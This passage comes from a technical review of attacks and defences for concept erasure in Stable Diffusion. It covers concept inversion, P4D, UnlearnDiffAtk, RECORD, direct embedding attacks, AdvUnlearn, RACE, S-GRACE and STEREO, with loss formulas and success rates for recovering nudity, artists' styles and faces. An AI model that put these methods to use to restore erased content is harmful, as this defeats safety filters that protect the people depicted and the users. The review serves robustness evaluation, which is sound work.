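The attack, called concept inversion, builds on textual inversion, an existing technique for teaching an image model a new word from a handful of pictures. The attacker adds a placeholder word to the vocabulary and searches for the best vector $v$ to represent it:

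$$v_* = \arg\min_v\; \mathbb{E}_{z,\epsilon,t}\,\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_*, t)\big\|_2^2$$

Here $z$ is the latent of an example picture, $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $z_t$ is the noisy latent made by adding the noise at level $t$. The prompt $c_*$ contains the placeholder word, so it depends on $v$. The erased model, with its weights $\theta$ frozen, predicts the noise as $\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_*, t)$, and its error is the squared difference between this prediction and $\epsilon$. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pictures, noise and noise levels, and $\arg\min$ gives the vector with the smallest average error.

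Developers train Stable Diffusion with this same loss, but here the gradient updates only one word's vector. If some vector makes the erased model good at denoising Van Gogh's paintings, a prompt with the placeholder in place of his name should produce a painting in his style.

The search has more options than a search for text, since the best vector need not match any word a person could type. This makes the attack a sensitive test of what the model can still do, but a customer who can only type prompts into a website cannot use it. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that the attack has limited practical use. It therefore does little to refute Kumari and colleagues' claim about text prompts.

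### Two defences that needed their own attack

The plain objective worked on the methods that edit weights, including ESD and UCE. It failed on Negative Prompt and SLD.

Negative Prompt comes from Stable Diffusion's user community. In ordinary guidance, the sampler starts from the prediction for an empty prompt and moves towards the prediction for the user's prompt $p$. Negative Prompt replaces the empty prompt with the unwanted concept $c$:

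$$\epsilon(z_t,c,t) + \alpha\,[\epsilon(z_t,p,t) - \epsilon(z_t,c,t)]$$

Each step now moves away from the concept. The formula suggests why plain inversion fails here. Because the model keeps its original weights, the search finds a synonym for the concept, whose prediction is close to $\epsilon(z_t,c,t)$. The bracket is then close to zero, so guidance has almost nothing to amplify.

Pham and colleagues therefore put the defence into the objective:

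$$v_* = \arg\min_v\; \mathbb{E}\,\Big\|\underbrace{\epsilon(z_t,t)+\alpha[\epsilon(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon(z_t,t)]}_{\text{no defence, real name}} - \underbrace{\big(\epsilon(z_t,c,t)+\alpha[\epsilon(z_t,c_*,t)-\epsilon(z_t,c,t)]\big)}_{\text{Negative Prompt, learned word}}\Big\|_2^2$$

The left side is the guided prediction the undefended model would make for the concept's real name, and the right side is the defended sampler's prediction for the learned word. The search is for a learned word that makes the two equal.

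Suppose that, for one entry of the latent, the model predicts 0.2 with an empty prompt and 0.5 with the concept's name, and that $\alpha = 3$. Without the defence, the guided prediction is 0.2 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.1. With a learned synonym, the model also predicts 0.5, so Negative Prompt reduces the guided prediction to 0.5 + 3 × 0 = 0.5. To get back to 1.1, the model has to predict 0.7 with the learned word, because 0.5 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.1. The plain objective does not guide the search toward a word whose prediction exceeds the concept's own by enough to offset what the defence subtracts.

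SLD needed more work. Its sampler subtracts a safety term $\gamma_t$ inside the guidance bracket:

$$\epsilon(z_t,t) + \alpha\,[\epsilon(z_t,p,t) - \epsilon(z_t,t) - \gamma_t]$$

The safety term depends on the prompt, because it acts mainly where the prompt would lead towards the unwanted concept. It also has momentum: part of its value carries over from earlier sampling steps, so an attacker cannot calculate it correctly from one noise level alone. Storing every earlier term during the search would take a great deal of memory, so Pham and colleagues calculated the safety term only at evenly spaced steps. At each of these, they adjusted the learned word to bring the defended prediction closer to the undefended one.

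An evaluator who had run only plain textual inversion on all seven methods would have wrongly called Negative Prompt and SLD robust. The original evaluation of Mixup Inference made the same mistake by attacking the network without computing gradients through the defence around it.

These two results are weak evidence about removal, though, because neither defence changes what the model has learned. The tailored attacks matter in a narrower case, where an attacker can supply a word vector but does not control the sampler.

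### How much came back

For objects, Pham and colleagues generated 500 images per class, first with the class name in the prompt and then with the learned word in its place. The score is the share of images for which an image classifier's top prediction was the erased class. For faces, they did the same with Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie, using a celebrity detector instead of the classifier. All the models were versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4.

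| Method | Objects, by name | Objects, learned word | Faces, by name | Faces, learned word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ESD | 0.2% | 60.1% | 0.4% | 60.7% |
| UCE | 2.9% | 59.4% | 0.0% | 62.3% |
| Ablating Concepts | 0.04% | 45.5% | 1.9% | 76.6% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 3.9% | 44.6% | 0.3% | 47.0% |
| Selective Amnesia | 10.6% | 40.3% | 4.8% | 67.1% |
| Negative Prompt | 28.6% | 76.2% | 44.7% | 73.2% |
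| SLD-Medium | 23.0% | 79.5% | 5.0% | 72.3% |

The unedited model scored 77.9% on objects and 90.9% on faces when prompted by name. The learned words therefore brought ESD and UCE about three quarters of the way back on objects, and SLD-Medium all the way. Across the seven methods, the average for objects rose from 9.9% to 57.9%. (The conference version of the paper gives 13.7% and 68.8%, because its averages cover only ESD, UCE, Negative Prompt and SLD.)

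ESD's starting figure of 0.2% is far below the 12.6% reported in its own paper. The gap is largest for churches, at 0.8% against 54.2%. Pham and colleagues trained their own ESD models for objects from the published code. These copies evidently suppressed the class names more strongly than the originals did, so the attack didn't succeed merely because the copies were weak.

Pham and colleagues describe all seven methods as effective when the prompt names the concept. This overstates the effectiveness of Negative Prompt, which still let through 62.4% of French horns and nearly half of the faces, and of SLD-Medium, which let through 60.2% of golf balls.

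Pham and colleagues also state that the attack can fully circumvent all seven methods, which is too strong if it means every concept. With UCE, the attack raised the share of images showing a French horn from 0.4% to 99.4%, but the share showing a golf ball only from 0.2% to 18.6%. With Forget-Me-Not, it recovered no churches or English springer spaniels, and chain saws in only 0.2% of images. Pham and colleagues noticed that the Forget-Me-Not models in these failed cases were also bad at drawing unrelated things, so their resistance to the attack is not a useful sort of robustness. They may have trained these models for too long, since Forget-Me-Not's developers had published no settings for objects and they had to choose the training length themselves.

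For styles, 50 people each gave 96 ratings. They saw five real works by an artist and one further picture, and rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the further picture had the same style. When the erased models were prompted with the artist's name, their pictures averaged 1.31. With the learned word, the average rose to 3.7 across all seven methods and 3.85 across the four in the main part of the conference paper. People rated these pictures higher than the unedited model's.

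The nudity test is harder to interpret. Pham and colleagues learned a word from 382 explicit images that the unedited model generated from I2P prompts. They put this word in front of all 4,703 prompts and counted exposed body parts with a detector. The average count was 99.75 for the unedited model, 26.2 for the erased models without the learned word and 170.93 with it. These seem to be averages over eight kinds of body part, because 8 × 99.75 is 798, close to the 796 that Gandikota and colleagues reported for the unedited model. If so, the 796 was probably also a count of body parts rather than images.

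The learned word pushes every prompt towards explicit content, including the many that had produced none before, so the results don't show that the attacked models were more prone to nudity than the original. A fairer ceiling would be the unedited model's count on the same prompts with the same word in front. The attack's effect also varied widely by method. The count rose from 12.5 to 252.6 for Ablating Concepts but only from 2.5 to 5 for Selective Amnesia, where Pham and colleagues say the attack was not effective. That model had also become worse at unrelated concepts.

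SLD comes in four strengths: Weak, Medium, Strong and Max. The attack overcame Weak, Medium and Strong in most cases and was least effective against Max. Max applies the safety term from the first sampling step, while the other settings apply it only after the picture's composition has started to form. Pham and colleagues warn that Max can completely change what a picture shows.

Schramowski and colleagues had said something similar when they introduced it. They recommended strong settings for sensitive uses, such as products for children, but thought Max probably conflicted with their aim of changing images as little as possible. People in their user study still judged 63.6% of Max's pictures to be at least as good as the unedited model's. That study used general prompts, so the loss of quality may occur mostly in pictures that come close to the unwanted concept. Max may also have resisted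 the attack partly because the attack only approximated the safety term. Pham and colleagues found that more memory gave a better approximation and a stronger attack.

### Erasure as input filtering

Pham and colleagues think that erasure methods work like input filters. The methods reduce $P(x \mid y)$, the probability of an image $x$ given a prompt $y$, but only for certain prompts. Removing the concept would mean reducing $P(x)$, the probability of the image over all prompts, which nobody can calculate in practice. Pham and colleagues suggest training against adversarial inputs instead, and several later defences do this.

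UCE fits this description closely, as its objective shows. For each cross-attention matrix, Gandikota and colleagues look for a new matrix $W$ that solves

$$\min_W\; \sum_{e \in E} \|We - t_e\|^2 + \sum_{k \in K} \|Wk - W_0 k\|^2$$

$E$ is a list of text vectors to erase, and $t_e$ is the output that should replace the old one for each vector $e$. If $e$ represents an artist's name, for example, $t_e$ could be the output for "art." $K$ is a list of text vectors whose outputs should stay as they were under the old matrix $W_0$. Every term in the objective involves a vector from one of these lists, and the objective doesn't use images.

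When $E$ contains one vector, the solution differs from the old matrix by a matrix of rank one, so the edit changes the output only in proportion to the incoming vector's component along a single direction. A text vector with no component along that direction gets exactly the same output as before. Text vectors have hundreds of dimensions, which leaves an attacker many other directions in which to search for a word that largely avoids the edited one.

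As further evidence, Pham and colleagues took word vectors they had learned on models with Van Gogh's style erased and used them on the original Stable Diffusion, where the vectors also produced his style. They infer that these vectors already led to the style before the edit and that the edit did not affect them. This is plausible but uncertain, because the erased and original models share most of their weights. A vector that assembled the style from thick brushstrokes, swirls and strong colours would probably also work on both.

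Several results are evidence against calling ESD a filter, if "filter" means a list of blocked words. ESD greatly reduced nudity on I2P prompts that never mention it, and erasing descriptions of the Eiffel Tower made the tower itself appear less often. ESD-u also edits layers that don't read the prompt directly.

The failure of plain inversion on Negative Prompt is perhaps the clearest evidence that the seven methods don't all merely filter out the concept's name. Such a filter would have let a new synonym through. Negative Prompt stopped it because the defence works on the model's predictions, so any word with the same effect leads to the same cancellation. But all seven methods work only for a limited range of inputs, and a search that takes the defence into account can usually find an input outside that range.

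### Whether inversion teaches the concept

The most serious objection to these results is that the attack might supply the concept itself. People use textual inversion to teach a model something new, such as a particular pet or toy, from a few pictures. The learned vector contains hundreds of numbers fitted to examples of the concept. An erased model might have lost Van Gogh's style and still reproduce it when given a vector that encodes the style in terms of other concepts it retains. The human ratings give this objection some support. Pham and colleagues fitted the vectors to real artworks, and the resulting pictures scored higher than those the unedited model made from the artist's name.

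Pham and colleagues anticipated the objection and ran two negative controls, in which they tried to learn words for concepts that a model had probably never seen. One control used four film characters and the unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4. They searched LAION-5B, the source of the model's training images, and found many copies of pictures of Sonic and Miles Morales, few of Gwen Stacy, and none of Spider-Man 2099, who appeared in a film released after the collection. Textual inversion worked significantly worse for Gwen Stacy and Spider-Man 2099.

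The similarity between characters makes this a stronger control. Miles Morales is also a version of Spider-Man, so the model had closely related material from which to build Spider-Man 2099, yet the attack still performed poorly. But the control used only four characters, some of which may be harder to draw than others, and an image search cannot prove that a character is absent from billions of pictures.

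The other control used a small model trained on handwritten digits without any zeros, and inversion worked worse for zero. The training data leave no doubt about what this model had learned, but a model of nine digits has very little from which to build a tenth. Stable Diffusion can produce an enormous range of shapes, textures and faces, so a learned word has far more to combine.

The controls show that how well textual inversion reproduces a concept depends heavily on what the model saw in training. They don't show how much of ESD's 60.1% came from knowledge that survived erasure, because Pham and colleagues present both controls as sample pictures and give no rate for a never-learned concept to subtract from that figure. "Significantly worse" could mean a score of 2% or 25% on a model that had never seen the object.

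The object results give some indirect evidence that the example pictures don't supply everything the attack recovers. The attack recovered golf balls in 18.6% of images from UCE, 28.6% from ESD and 98.8% from SLD-Medium, which keeps the original model's weights. If the pictures supplied everything, these rates should hardly differ, so the outcome depends heavily on the state of the model under attack. The rates still don't show whether knowledge was lost or only became harder to reach, and for models that erasure has damaged, a low rate may reflect only the damage.

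The objection probably has most force for faces. Any image model has learned a great deal about faces in general, and 25 photographs may be enough to describe one in particular. Results for two famous actors cannot settle this without a comparison with people who were not in the training data. For objects, the most direct control would be to train the same kind of model on data without golf balls, for example, then run the same attack with the same example pictures and score the results with the same classifier. At the scale of Stable Diffusion, that would mean retraining a large model from scratch, and avoiding this expense was one of the main reasons for developing concept erasure.

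## AdvUnlearn: a defence trained against one kind of attack

Pham and colleagues had suggested training erased models against adversarial inputs. AdvUnlearn, a 2024 method, does this. It greatly reduced the success of P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk, the two attacks that had become the usual tests for erased models. Later researchers defeated this defence by searching for prompts more effectively and by giving the model inputs other than prompts.

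### P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk

Concept inversion produces a vector, which can't be typed as a prompt. P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk search for real tokens, so a successful attack yields a prompt that a customer could paste into a website. The search still requires the erased model's weights.

Chin, Jiang and colleagues introduced P4D in *Prompting4Debugging* (2023). The attack runs the erased model and the original side by side on the same noisy latent $z_t$ and compares their predictions:

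$$L_{\text{P4D}}(p) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,p,t) - \epsilon_0(z_t,c,t)\big\|_2^2$$

Here $p$ is the candidate prompt, $c$ is a prompt that names the concept, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the erased model's prediction and $\epsilon_0$ is the original model's. When this loss is small, the erased model's prediction for $p$ is close to the original's prediction for $c$. Chin and colleagues tested P4D on I2P prompts that existing safety mechanisms had handled, and it made about half of them produce unwanted content.

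UnlearnDiffAtk does without the original model. It compares the erased model's prediction with the noise $\epsilon$ that the evaluator added to a picture of the concept:

$$L_{\text{UDA}}(p) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,p,t) - \epsilon\big\|_2^2$$

Concept inversion uses the same loss, but it adjusts a free vector where UnlearnDiffAtk has to choose tokens.

The idea behind UnlearnDiffAtk is that a diffusion model can also classify pictures. Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, give the derivation. Let $E_i$ be the model's average squared error on noisy versions of a picture $x$ when the prompt is $c_i$. If all the prompts are equally likely beforehand, then approximately

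$$P(c_i \mid x) = \frac{\exp(-E_i)}{\sum_j \exp(-E_j)}$$

If one prompt has an error of 1.0 and another has an error of 2.0, the first gets a probability of 0.368 / (0.368 + 0.135), or 73%. Lowering a candidate prompt's error raises its probability, so UnlearnDiffAtk in effect searches for a label that the erased model would assign to a picture of the concept.

The two losses differ only in their targets. Suppose that, for one entry of the latent, the added noise was 0.60 and the original model, given the concept's name, predicts 0.55. P4D then pulls the erased model's prediction towards 0.55, and UnlearnDiffAtk pulls it towards 0.60. Since the original model predicts noise well, the targets are usually close and the attacks give similar results. When Zhang and colleagues ran both attacks on six models with nudity erased, the success rates never differed by more than 4.3 percentage points.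 An evaluation that reports both therefore comes close to reporting one attack twice, the kind of padding Carlini and colleagues warned about. The practical difference is that P4D requires the original model, which a developer could keep private, whereas UnlearnDiffAtk requires only a suitable picture.

Tokens are discrete, so neither attack can move a prompt slightly in the direction of the gradient. *On the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Beerens, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) describes how each attack handles this. P4D adjusts continuous vectors and projects them onto the vectors of real tokens. UnlearnDiffAtk gives each token in the vocabulary a weight at each position and adjusts the weights. Both attacks therefore search partly among mixtures that are not prompts, and a good mixture may turn into a poor prompt.

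Zhang and colleagues proposed UnlearnDiffAtk as a robustness benchmark, and later erasure papers have used it as one. Several of the same researchers then designed AdvUnlearn.

### An attack inside the training loop

AdvUnlearn applies adversarial training, the defence that had held up best for image classifiers, to ESD. It solves one optimisation problem inside another:

$$\min_\theta\; \ell_{\text{ESD}}(\theta, c^*) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_r\big\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,r,t) - \epsilon_0(z_t,r,t)\big\|_2^2 \quad \text{where} \quad c^* = \arg\min_{c'} L_{\text{P4D}}(c')$$

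The inner problem, on the right, is an attack on the current model. It puts a random vector in front of the concept's name and adjusts that vector to reduce the P4D loss. The result is the adversarial prompt $c^*$.

The outer problem is the defence. Its first term, $\ell_{\text{ESD}}$, is ESD's ordinary training loss, applied to $c^*$ instead of the concept's plain name. The second term preserves the model's other behaviour by penalising the edited model when its predictions on ordinary prompts $r$ from a retain set differ from the original model's, and $\gamma$ sets the size of the penalty. After each update of the weights, the inner attack starts again on the new model.

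AdvUnlearn's formula describes a search over prompts with a limited number of altered tokens, but the algorithm's inner attack adjusts a continuous vector and never converts it into a token. AdvUnlearn was therefore trained on some inputs that nobody could type, which matters for explaining its later failures.

Zhang and colleagues added the second term because image quality fell in their first trial, which simply combined ESD with the inner attack to erase nudity. UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate dropped from 73.24% to 43.48%, but the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) rose from 18.18 to 26.48. FID compares the statistics of generated images with those of real photographs, and a lower score is better.

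They then built a retain set of 243 prompts of the form "a photo of" some everyday object, and used a language model to exclude objects likely to lead to nudity. This restored the pictures but gave back about 21 of the 30 points gained in robustness. The larger improvement came from training the text encoder in place of the denoiser:

| Method | Part trained | ASR, UnlearnDiffAtk | FID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
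| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | none | 100% | 16.70 |
| ESD | denoiser | 73.24% | 18.18 |
| ESD with adversarial training | denoiser | 43.48% | 26.48 |
| AdvUnlearn | denoiser | 64.79% | 19.88 |
| ESD | text encoder | 3.52% | 59.10 |
| AdvUnlearn | text encoder | 21.13% | 19.34 |

Plain ESD on the text encoder has the lowest attack success rate in the table, even though it uses no adversarial training, because it ruined the encoder. A model that can barely draw anything will rarely draw nudity, so an attack success rate can't be interpreted without a measure of image quality. Two other erasers, ScissorHands and EraseDiff, had attack success rates of 7.04% and 2.11% on nudity, but their FIDs were 128.53 and 233.31, and they produced similar images regardless of the prompt.

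### What AdvUnlearn achieved

The final version did well on all six concepts that Zhang and colleagues tested. For Van Gogh's style, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on 2% of prompts, compared with 36% for ESD. For churches the rates were 6% and 60%, for parachutes 14% and 58%, for tench (a fish) 4% and 48%, and for garbage trucks 8% and 26%. For each of these five concepts, FID stayed within about 1.5 of the unedited model's.

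The trained encoder cut the attack success rate for nudity from 95.74% to 16.20% when plugged into Stable Diffusion 1.5 with no further training. The rate fell less in DreamShaper and Protogen, which differ more from version 1.4. It dropped from 90.14% to 61.27% in DreamShaper and from 83.10% to 42.96% in Protogen.

AdvUnlearn is a useful defence that lowers the success rate of a white-box search from 60% to 6%, and other groups have also found low attack success rates against it. In tests by Yin and colleagues, Ring-A-Bell prompts succeeded in 16.90% of cases for nudity and never for Van Gogh's style.

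It is less clear how far the result extends beyond this one attack. Zhang and colleagues tested with UnlearnDiffAtk because they considered it an unseen attack, since its loss differs from the P4D loss used in training. But the two losses have almost the same targets, and P4D's success rate against the finished model was only slightly lower, at 19.72%.

Zhang and colleagues also used UnlearnDiffAtk while designing the defence. They compared values of $\gamma$ by the attack's success rate, which rose from 13.18% at 0.1 to 36.63% at 0.7. They compared retain sets the same way, and the alternatives gave rates between 38.03% and 51.41%. Finally, they tested where to put the adversarial vector during training. Placing it in front of the concept's name gave 21.13%, replacing the name gave 36.63%, and adding the vector to the name gave 45.07%. UnlearnDiffAtk also puts its tokens in front of the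 prompt, so the best training attack had the same layout as the test. This is not improper, but the final 21.13% measures resistance to a test the designers had tuned against.

Zhang and colleagues also ran other attacks on the finished model. Two other text-search attacks succeeded less often than UnlearnDiffAtk, at 5.63% or below for nudity. Concept inversion succeeded far more often on every concept, with 39.44% for nudity, 28% for Van Gogh's style and 48% for parachutes. They found this unsurprising, since a learned vector can represent objects that a model has never encountered, and kept UnlearnDiffAtk as their main test among text-based attacks.

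### RECORD: the same loss with a better search

Beerens and colleagues suspected that existing attacks failed to find some effective prompts. Their attack, RECORD, keeps the P4D loss and changes only the token search.

RECORD starts from a random string of tokens and works on one position at a time, in random order, while holding the others fixed. At each position, it tries a sample of random tokens and averages the gradients of the loss, which gives a rough estimate of the loss for every token in the vocabulary. It then computes the actual loss for the tokens with the lowest estimates and picks the lowest. It makes the replacement only if the loss also falls on a fixed reference set of noisy images, so that it doesn't accept a token that did well only because of the particular noise sampled. After the last position, it starts another pass.

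Two features of this search probably matter. RECORD evaluates only prompts made of real tokens, so nothing is lost in a final conversion, and it averages over many tokens, which gives a broader view of the loss than the gradient at one point. Tramèr and colleagues had used a similar remedy against k-WTA. The search must eventually settle, because each accepted change lowers the loss on the reference set and the number of possible prompts is finite. However, it may settle on a prompt that no single replacement can improve, even if a better one exists.

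Beerens and colleagues compared RECORD with P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk on the erased models that Zhang and colleagues released. Each attack could use 64 tokens and produced 50 prompts for each model, and the model generated ten images from each prompt. The first four columns of numbers are for AdvUnlearn, and the last is for ESD, included for comparison.

| Erased concept | No attack | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | RECORD | RECORD on ESD |
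| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Van Gogh's style | 0.8% | 2.8% | 2.8% | 33.0% | 64.0% |
| Church | 1.6% | 7.0% | 1.4% | 57.0% | 75.2% |
| Garbage truck | 0.2% | 34.2% | 0.2% | 50.0% | 38.8% |
| Parachute | 0.2% | 2.0% | 1.2% | 35.6% | 44.6% |
| Nudity | 38.4% | 17.0% | 14.2% | 39.2% | 70.6% |

More than half of the images generated from RECORD's prompts showed a church, although an evaluator using only the two standard attacks would have concluded that AdvUnlearn had erased churches almost perfectly. RECORD used the same loss as P4D and had the same access, so P4D's 7.0% success rate reflected the limits of its search.

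The comparison probably overstates RECORD's advantage somewhat. UnlearnDiffAtk normally adds a few tokens to a prompt that already describes a scene, but here it had to build a long prompt nearly from scratch. Beerens and colleagues had to set its first few tokens to the concept's name because it otherwise made no progress. It scored only 5.4% for Van Gogh's style on ESD, where Zhang and colleagues had measured 36%. The claim in Beerens and colleagues' introduction that RECORD beats earlier attacks tenfold therefore depends partly on weak baselines. This problem doesn't affect the 33.0% and 57.0% figures, which count images that AdvUnlearn generated.

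For nudity, RECORD's 39.2% is barely above the 38.4% from the plain prompt with no attack, so this row is weak evidence of what the search adds. AdvUnlearn still does better than ESD on three of the other four concepts, but by much less than the original tests suggested. For churches, the ratio between the two defences falls from ten to one under UnlearnDiffAtk to about four to three under RECORD, although the two studies used different detectors and counted different items.

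RECORD isn't the strongest possible search either. One of the checks from 2019 is that giving an attacker more freedom should never lower the success rate. As the prompt limit increased from 16 to 32 to 64 tokens, RECORD's success rate on AdvUnlearn rose as expected for Van Gogh's style, from 13.6% to 29.4% to 33.0%, but fell for garbage trucks, from 63.8% to 59.6% to 50.0%. A longer prompt can contain nearly anything a shorter one can, so the search must have missed good long prompts, and the 50.0% in the table is too low. Memory limits also forced Beerens and colleagues to judge each candidate on only one noisy image at a time.

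This is what Tramèr and colleagues call T5, trying different ways of optimising the loss and running them to convergence. It is also an instance of T6, which says that adversarial training is only as good as the attack used in it. AdvUnlearn's inner attack is a short gradient search from a random start, so the encoder was not trained to resist prompts that this search missed.

### Attacks that do not use text

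The model converts a prompt into tokens, then into one vector per token, and the text encoder turns those vectors into the embedding that the denoiser receives. P4D, UnlearnDiffAtk and RECORD attack at the token stage. Concept inversion attacks at the vector stage, using a vector that corresponds to no token but still passes through the encoder.

*BARRIER* (Miksa, Krukowski and colleagues, 2026) lists results for nudity at both stages, along with Ring-A-Bell. Its method limits how much a layer's response can change outside the region linked to the erased concept, and uses no adversarial training. RECE is an eraser that repeats an edit like UCE's on vectors it finds by attacking the model.

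| Method | No attack | UnlearnDiffAtk | Ring-A-Bell | Concept inversion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 74.73% | 90.27% | 90.52% | 94.73% |
| ESD | 3.15% | 43.15% | 35.79% | 86.31% |
| RECE | 4.21% | 53.08% | 9.47% | 46.31% |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.05% | 3.40% | 0.00% | 66.31% |
| BARRIER | 3.15% | 37.89% | 16.84% | 13.68% |

AdvUnlearn is the best of these methods against both prompt attacks, but worse than RECE and BARRIER against concept inversion. RECE ranks last among the erasers on UnlearnDiffAtk and second on concept inversion, so its rank in a paper that reported only one of these attacks would depend on which one. Miksa and colleagues attribute AdvUnlearn's low rates to its designers optimising it directly against these attacks. That explanation fits the two prompt attacks but not concept inversion, where AdvUnlearn's rate is almost five times BARRIER's.

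BARRIER's own row should be read with some caution, because concept inversion does much worse than UnlearnDiffAtk there. This is odd, since a learned vector is not limited to real tokens. The two searches are not strictly comparable, as UnlearnDiffAtk looks for several tokens for each prompt while concept inversion usually learns one word for all of them. But the result may also mean that concept inversion needed adapting to this defence, as it did for Negative Prompt and SLD.

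Three groups have reported success rates for concept inversion against AdvUnlearn on nudity: 39.44% from Zhang and colleagues, 57.75% from Yin and colleagues, and 66.31% from Miksa and colleagues. The rates vary widely, but in each paper concept inversion succeeds much more often than UnlearnDiffAtk.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the larger space of continuous vectors, but that can't be the whole explanation, because AdvUnlearn's inner attack also used continuous vectors. Yin and colleagues point to how extensively each attack searches. Concept inversion samples noise many times to learn its vector, whereas AdvUnlearn's inner attack samples it once at each of a few steps. AdvUnlearn's training also always put the adversarial vector in front of the concept's name in the prompt, a restriction that doesn't apply to a learned word.

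An attacker can also bypass the encoder and give an embedding directly to the denoiser. Beerens and colleagues searched for such embeddings, and against AdvUnlearn the attack succeeded on 98.6% of images for nudity, 92.8% for Van Gogh's style and 96.6% for churches. When they used the P4D loss instead of the plain one, the rate for churches was 100%.

Beerens and colleagues point out that success of this kind is guaranteed in principle against AdvUnlearn. The denoiser is still the original Stable Diffusion denoiser, so any embedding that produced a Van Gogh before the erasure will still produce one. Someone with the weights doesn't need to search for an embedding, because they can put the original, publicly available text encoder back as easily as Zhang and colleagues plugged theirs into other models. Tramèr and colleagues would class this under T2, their advice to find the parts a defence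 depends on, since AdvUnlearn depends only on its text encoder.

AdvUnlearn leaves everything the denoiser learned about the concept intact, so the objection that concept inversion might supply the concept itself doesn't apply here. That objection is serious for methods that edit the denoiser. However low its attack success rates are, AdvUnlearn suppresses the concept by design.

Attacks that enter at a later stage expose a different kind of failure from RECORD and count against a different claim. Zhang and colleagues set out to make erased models robust to adversarial prompts, and RECORD is evidence against that claim because its prompts consist of ordinary tokens. Concept inversion and the embedding search need an attacker who can enter vectors. The threat model of a public release includes such attackers, but that of a closed website does not, so AdvUnlearn may still be a sensible choice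 there. Even if a developer fixed the first problem by training against RECORD, the denoiser would remain unchanged.

### RACE and S-GRACE

Other adversarially trained erasers are uneven in the same way. RACE, introduced in *R.A.C.E* (Kim, Min and Yang, 2024), trains the denoiser against small changes to the concept's embedding. Attacks such as concept inversion average over many noise levels, but *R.A.C.E* showed that optimising at a single level could bring nudity back on an ESD model. This attack needed little enough computation to be repeated throughout training.

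At each training step, RACE looks for a change $\delta$ to the embedding $c$ of the concept's name that best restores the concept, with no entry of $\delta$ larger than a fixed limit. It then trains the model on

$$\big\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c+\delta, t) - \big(\epsilon_0(z_t,t) - \eta\,[\epsilon_0(z_t,c,t) - \epsilon_0(z_t,t)]\big)\big\|_2^2$$

The right-hand part is ESD's usual target for the plain name, so RACE teaches the model to treat embeddings close to the name's as it treats the name itself. When Kim and colleagues also put the changed embedding into the target, FID was 33.12 instead of 25.16.

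For nudity, RACE cut the success rate of UnlearnDiffAtk from 80% to 47% and that of P4D from 75% to 49%, but FID worsened from 18.88 to 25.16. It did much better on Van Gogh's style, cutting UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate from 36% to 4% with little loss of image quality. For violence, it cut the rate only from 79% to 68%. An extra penalty on changes to the weights improved FID for nudity slightly, to 24.42, but raised UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate to 62%.

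Kim and colleagues describe textual inversion as an adversarial attack and cite Pham and colleagues, but they used only prompts in their own tests. Yin and colleagues later ran concept inversion on RACE, and the attack succeeded in 71.13% of cases for nudity.

An experiment by Beerens and colleagues suggests why protecting the embeddings near a concept's name isn't enough. They started embedding searches on an ESD model from many random points, some near the phrase "a painting in the style of van Gogh" and others far from it. In every region they sampled, they found a nearby embedding that brought the style back. RECORD's successful prompts also stayed far from the target phrase. Beerens and colleagues did not test RACE, but if its embedding space is similar, training around the concept's name covers only one of a great many regions from which the concept can be recovered.

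Yin and colleagues' method, S-GRACE, addresses the weakness of the inner attack. To save time, AdvUnlearn tests its adversarial vector on one random noise sample at each step, and RACE uses the same sample throughout. Yin and colleagues compared both shortcuts with a fuller search, which used ten samples per step, on partly erased ESD models. They used a standard image-text score to measure how well the resulting images matched the concept. The fuller search recovered more of the concept, with an average score of 26.22, compared with 24.97 for AdvUnlearn's shortcut and 23.79 for RACE's.

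S-GRACE keeps the single sample and adds a term that rewards vectors the original text encoder represents as close in meaning to the concept. This raised the score to 24.73. It then trains the text encoder to move these vectors away from the concept, towards something similar but harmless. Almost all of S-GRACE's robustness depends on the added term. Without it, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on 73.94% of nudity prompts, compared with 12.68% for the full method.

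In one comparison, S-GRACE erased a concept in four minutes, while AdvUnlearn took 1,170. Yin and colleagues describe S-GRACE's robustness as state of the art. All three prompt attacks they ran for nudity succeeded less often against S-GRACE than against AdvUnlearn, and S-GRACE nearly halved the success rate of UnlearnDiffAtk. But concept inversion, an attack that enters vectors, succeeded slightly more often against S-GRACE (59.86%) than against AdvUnlearn (57.75%).

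Yin and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that S-GRACE remains vulnerable to concept inversion, and they include the figures in their discussion of its limits. *SuMa* (2025), which proposes another eraser, likewise reports that concept inversion still works on AdvUnlearn and RACE. The exception in both papers is STEREO, which uses concept inversion as its training attack. Yin and colleagues measured a 5.63% success rate for concept inversion against STEREO.

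## STEREO and tests that do not rely on prompts

Concept inversion beat AdvUnlearn, RACE and S-GRACE. *STEREO* (Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) trains an eraser against concept inversion itself, and it resists the words that concept inversion learns far better than those three methods do. Later tests of STEREO mostly leave the prompt unchanged. They make the erased model finish a partly made picture, add noise during sampling, or start the model from specially chosen noise. Some of these tests bring the concept back much more often than a learned word does, but they give the model part of the concept to start with, so a success is harder to interpret.

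### How STEREO searches and erases

The name is short for "Search Thoroughly Enough" and "Robustly Erase Once", the method's two stages.

The search stage alternates between erasing and attacking. Each round trains the denoiser with a loss much like ESD's, then uses textual inversion on example images from the original model to learn a word that makes the trained model produce the concept again. The next round also erases that word, so a different one is needed for the next attack.

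Repeated rounds badly degrade the model's image quality. For nudity, FID rose from 14.13 to 50.32 by the end of this stage. Concept inversion still succeeded against the resulting model 54.73% of the time, according to Srivatsan and colleagues' own figures, although they call the model highly robust. They discard it and keep only the learned words.

The erasing stage starts again from the original model and trains it towards a new target:

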